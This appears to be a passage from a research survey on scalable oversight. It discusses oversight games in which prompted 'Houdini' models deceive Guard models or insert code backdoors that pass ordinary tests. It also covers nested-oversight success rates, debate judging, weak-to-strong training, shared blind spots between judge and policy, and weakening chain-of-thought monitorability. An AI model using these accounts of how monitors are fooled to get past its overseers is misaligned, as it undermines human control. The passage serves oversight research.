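| Mafia | Rises | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat |

In Debate, stronger Houdinis argue better for the right answer as well as the wrong one, so they gain no advantage over the judge. This held on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, general ability made little difference to either side.

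In Backdoor Code, the systems being overseen improved much faster than their overseers because they became better at programming. A fault counts only if the program still passes its ordinary tests and then fails on an input that the Houdini has chosen, and weaker models often could not write one. The difference in improvement makes Backdoor Code look the most worrying, but among the faults that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. Even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

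Prediction 2 was that a larger evaluator helps even when the policy is larger than the evaluator. In three of these games, more capable Guards did better, and the fitted lines don't jump where the Guard becomes more capable than the Houdini. This only partly supports the prediction, because the Guards differed in capability, not just in size, and didn't learn during the games.

### What a 400-point gap does to the overseer

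Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability. The last column below shows the lead at the game itself that would produce the same success rate in a single match.

| Game | Estimated success | Equivalent lead at the game |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard by 12 points |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Houdini by 323 points |
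| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini by 382 points |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Houdini by 394 points |

If general ability carried over to a game point for point and the rules favoured neither side, a Guard would always have a 9% chance of beating a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability. A game can differ from this in two ways. The first is the slope, which is the number of points a player gains in the game for each point of general ability. If the rules still favour neither side, the Guard's chance is 24% when the Houdini's slope is 0.5 and 50% when it is zero. The second is the advantage that the rules give one side. If the Guard is 300 points ahead in the game at equal general ability, a Houdini with a slope of 1 that gains 400 points ends up only 100 points ahead, and the Guard wins 36% of the time.

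An estimate close to 9% does not mean that Wargames behaves like the simple case, because a Houdini's rating in that game hardly depends on its general ability. The extra 400 points therefore cannot explain why the Guard does so badly. The rules must favour the Houdini heavily at that level, and the same Guard would probably lose almost as often to a system no more capable than itself.

Debate's figure is also less encouraging than it looks. A judge who picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, whereas a player who acts at random in the other three games almost never wins. At a gap of 400 points, the debate judge is estimated to do hardly better than chance.

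### Turning each overseen model into the next overseer

These estimates already include the benefit of dividing a large capability gap into smaller ones. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable. If this works, people trust the second model too and use it to oversee a third. *Confirmation bias* describes an earlier version of the idea, recursive reward modelling, in which increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

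Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Take a total gap of $\Delta$ points in general ability, divided into $n$ equal steps, and suppose both slopes are 1. Let $A$ be the Guard's lead at the game over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

$$P = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

For a gap of 400 points this gives:

| Steps | No advantage for the Guard | Guard's advantage of 400 points |
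|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Nested oversight, which divides the gap between overseer and system into smaller steps, can help only if the rules already favour the Guard. In an even game, each smaller step is easier than the original one but still more likely to fail than succeed, so extra steps lower the overall chance of success. When the Guard has an advantage, dividing the gap helps up to a point. For example, with a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 800 points, success rises from 50% in one step to 88% in four.

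Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best when the rules strongly favour the Houdini. When they strongly favour the Guard, the best number of steps approaches

$$n = \frac{\Delta \ln 10}{400}$$

which is about one step for every 174 points. For each of the four real games, they used the fitted slopes and chose the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success. The percentages for a 400-point gap are therefore the best that this kind of chain could achieve, and they generally fall further as the gap widens.

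They compare such figures with safety standards for other technologies. American regulators require a nuclear reactor's annual chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000. For a single oversight game to fail that rarely, the Guard would have to be 1,600 points ahead. Repetition makes the requirement stricter. If oversight had a 1% chance of failing each time and one failure meant permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control would drop to half after 69 attempts.

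### Extending the lines beyond the tested models

The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap was 274 points, short of 400. The headline estimates come from extending straight lines past the data, assuming that none of the lines levels off.

The counting game shows that such lines can level off. If the Guard's rating levels off first, the estimates are too optimistic, and if the Houdini's does, they are too pessimistic. Either could happen in Backdoor Code. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their faults worked, but they can't improve this way once all their faults work. After that, the result would depend on how well they hid the faults, which did not change with general ability in this experiment. But unlike the test programs, real software has many files that interact, which might give a stronger model more ways to use its ability.

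The experiments ran between February and April 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. Chatbot Arena also measures which answers people prefer, which matches general ability only roughly. A model with a pleasant style could score well there and still be a poor Guard.

A more important limitation for training is that the Houdinis deceived their Guards because they were prompted to, and did not learn from the Guards' verdicts. The games therefore provide no evidence about prediction 5, which concerns evaluators that stop learning, and little about prediction 4, that a policy can exploit even a large evaluator if it searches for long enough. Like KataGo's rating in ordinary games, a Guard's rating against prompted opponents may be a poor guide to its performance against a policy that has spent thousands of steps learning to satisfy it.

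### Weak judges of debates between stronger models

The Debate game extended experiments by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), who stated their main finding in their paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The opposite result was equally plausible, since a persuasive debater can also argue well for a falsehood. They ran each debate again with the sides swapped, so that a judge's tendency to favour one speaker would not look like a tendency to favour the truth.

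That work used a single task, in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. They also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. When the consultant was randomly assigned to defend the right answer or a wrong one, judges did better with debate on every task.

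Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because a consultant assigned at random argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. Against the harder baseline of a judge with no help, debate improved judgments when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results on the other tasks were mixed. In those tasks the judge has all the information and lacks only the ability to use it, which is closer to the position of a person overseeing a superhuman system.

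Both studies tested only a few judges. Engels and colleagues, who modelled their Debate game on the second study, compared judges across almost the full range of their models, so they could show that more capable judges did better. But they used only 20 questions from each source, and a judge that guesses will get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time. The trend across judges is therefore more reliable than any one judge's score.

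Debate also depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested a version of this by having people discuss factual questions with a language model that argued for either a true or a false answer. When people were unsure of their own answer, the model was equally persuasive either way. It was relatively less successful at arguing for a false answer only when people were already confident of the right one.

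People gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so only about 12% of all initial answers were both confident and correct. In the experiment that compared language models with human persuaders, truth gave the models a smaller advantage, which may mean that the advantage will shrink as models become more persuasive. These conversations do not show that debate fails, because nobody argued the other side, but they do show that a judge who starts out unsure depends heavily on the opposing debater.

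### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A weak overseer might be useful even when many of its judgements are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model could learn from a weaker model's mistaken labels and end up better than its teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the method, which later studies have also used:

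1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling for the student.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

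If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0, and one that did as well as if every label had been correct would score 1.

A strong model can outperform its supervisor because it already learned much of what it needs before training on the weak labels. That training may only have to teach it which of its existing abilities to use. If the labels are mostly right, and the mistakes follow no pattern that the model can easily learn, it may learn the intended task and ignore many of the errors.

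The method works less well when the supervisor is far behind the student. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested this with image classifiers, using AlexNet, a small network from 2012, as the supervisor and training it for different numbers of iterations. The student's accuracy ceiling was 0.74. The PGR, the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, was high when the supervisor was close to that ceiling and fell steadily as the supervisor dropped further behind. AlexNet's number of parameters did not change, so the PGR fell because the supervisor was less capable, even though the capacity ratio stayed the same.

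Theory also puts much of the responsibility on the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower limits on the student's error in classification. The main constraints come from the weak model and the training objective, so the supervisor has to be accurate and has to express the right amount of confidence. For tasks with numerical answers, the analysis shows that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree:

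$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{supervisor}} - \text{disagreement}$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that has learned to match every label no longer disagrees with the supervisor, so it has no guaranteed improvement. This is one reason to stop training early, and the classification results also support doing so.

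Under prediction 3, the first qualities lost are those the evaluator cannot represent. In these experiments, a student that answers correctly where its supervisor was wrong has kept an ability that the supervisor lacks, so weak supervision does not always destroy such abilities. However, the supervisor labels its examples before the student trains on them, so the student never gets a higher score for finding an answer that the supervisor misjudges. The prediction could still hold for policies trained against a judge, which do get higher scores for such answers.

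### Mistakes that judge and judged have in common

Burns and colleagues also studied how much students imitate their supervisors' mistakes. To discourage imitation, they added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their language tasks. The term should help most when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong. If the student already makes the same mistake as its supervisor, extra confidence can only reinforce it.

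Shared mistakes are a problem for any overseer. Suppose a policy answers yes-or-no questions, and the judge approves an answer whenever it agrees with its own. The policy is wrong on 10% of the questions:

| Judge | Wrong answers the judge approves, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong on 10%, independently of the policy | 1% |
| Wrong on 20%, independently of the policy | 2% |
| Wrong on 10%, always on the same questions as the policy | 10% |

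The judge in the second row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the third, but accepts a fifth as many wrong answers. For this purpose, a weaker judge that makes different mistakes from the policy is better than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes. However, the second-row judge also rejects correct answers on 18% of all questions, while the third-row judge rejects none.

In the third row, the judge and policy make the same mistakes and agree on every question, so a developer without the right answers might conclude that both are reliable. This risk is probably greatest when the two models come from the same family or learned from the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suspected something similar when a verifier the same size as its prover failed to become more robust. Making the judge larger helps here only if it also removes the shared mistakes.

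Nested oversight is especially exposed to shared blind spots, because each overseer is a model that the previous one approved. The formula for a chain of steps assumes that each step is independent. If five independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chain succeeds 59% of the time. If all five depend on the same blind spot, the chain succeeds 90% of the time, but in the other 10% of cases every step fails and no later overseer catches what the first one missed. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between the steps could make errors either worse or better, and their experiments test only single steps.

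### Judging proposals for safety research

If AI systems are to help with alignment research, some will have to judge ideas whose value nobody can check in advance. The *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how well current models do this, using 92 pairs of research proposals. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred.

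Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least 2 points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs.

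The filtering was necessary because the researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, other researchers agreed with a given preference, whether confident or not, only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed with confident preferences 68% of the time. Human accuracy on the final benchmark is an estimated 77%, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the label.

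The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the weakest scored about 41%. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. None of the other models in that comparison improved consistently.

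Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had answered the same question.

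This second bias makes it possible to test prediction 3, which requires measuring an evaluator's weaknesses before training starts. The prediction implies that if developers trained a policy to write proposals that such a judge prefers, the proposals would follow the question more and more closely without becoming better research.

The human score is a modest standard because, under the schedule, researchers had only about six minutes to assess each proposal and four more to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* made a similar calculation and objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes be right.

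Newer models did not reliably judge better. The models that Baig and colleagues tested came out between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, and all except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, the benchmark could miss a small improvement. But general capability rose considerably over those months, so this may be a task on which a Guard's rating barely rises with general ability.

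Judging research without feedback seems to be the hard part. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem, with a separate AI system writing the code and reporting the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time for experiments. It could run an experiment, see that an idea had failed and try another, whereas a model in *TASTE* has only the text of two plans. The two benchmarks tested different models on different problems, but together they are evidence against the assumption that a system good enough to do research must be good enough to judge it.

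### Overseeing models in use

Oversight continues after training, when AI agents carry out long tasks for users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. They can look at its actions, outputs and any other available evidence, including the reasoning many models write out before they act.

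The overseer is often no weaker than the system it oversees. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one frontier agent to watch another. In May 2026, the institute warned in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of this kind of monitoring could erode as AI develops. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that, in pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

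In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. The researchers measured this indirectly and describe their measures as imperfect.

These findings affect how much one can trust an overseer's rating from earlier experiments. Engels and colleagues used models from early 2025 to fit each Guard's performance to its general ability. If newer systems give their overseers less evidence to judge by, a Guard of the same general ability will win less often than the fitted line predicts. Even a Guard as large as the system it watches may then miss what an equally capable Guard would have caught in earlier systems.
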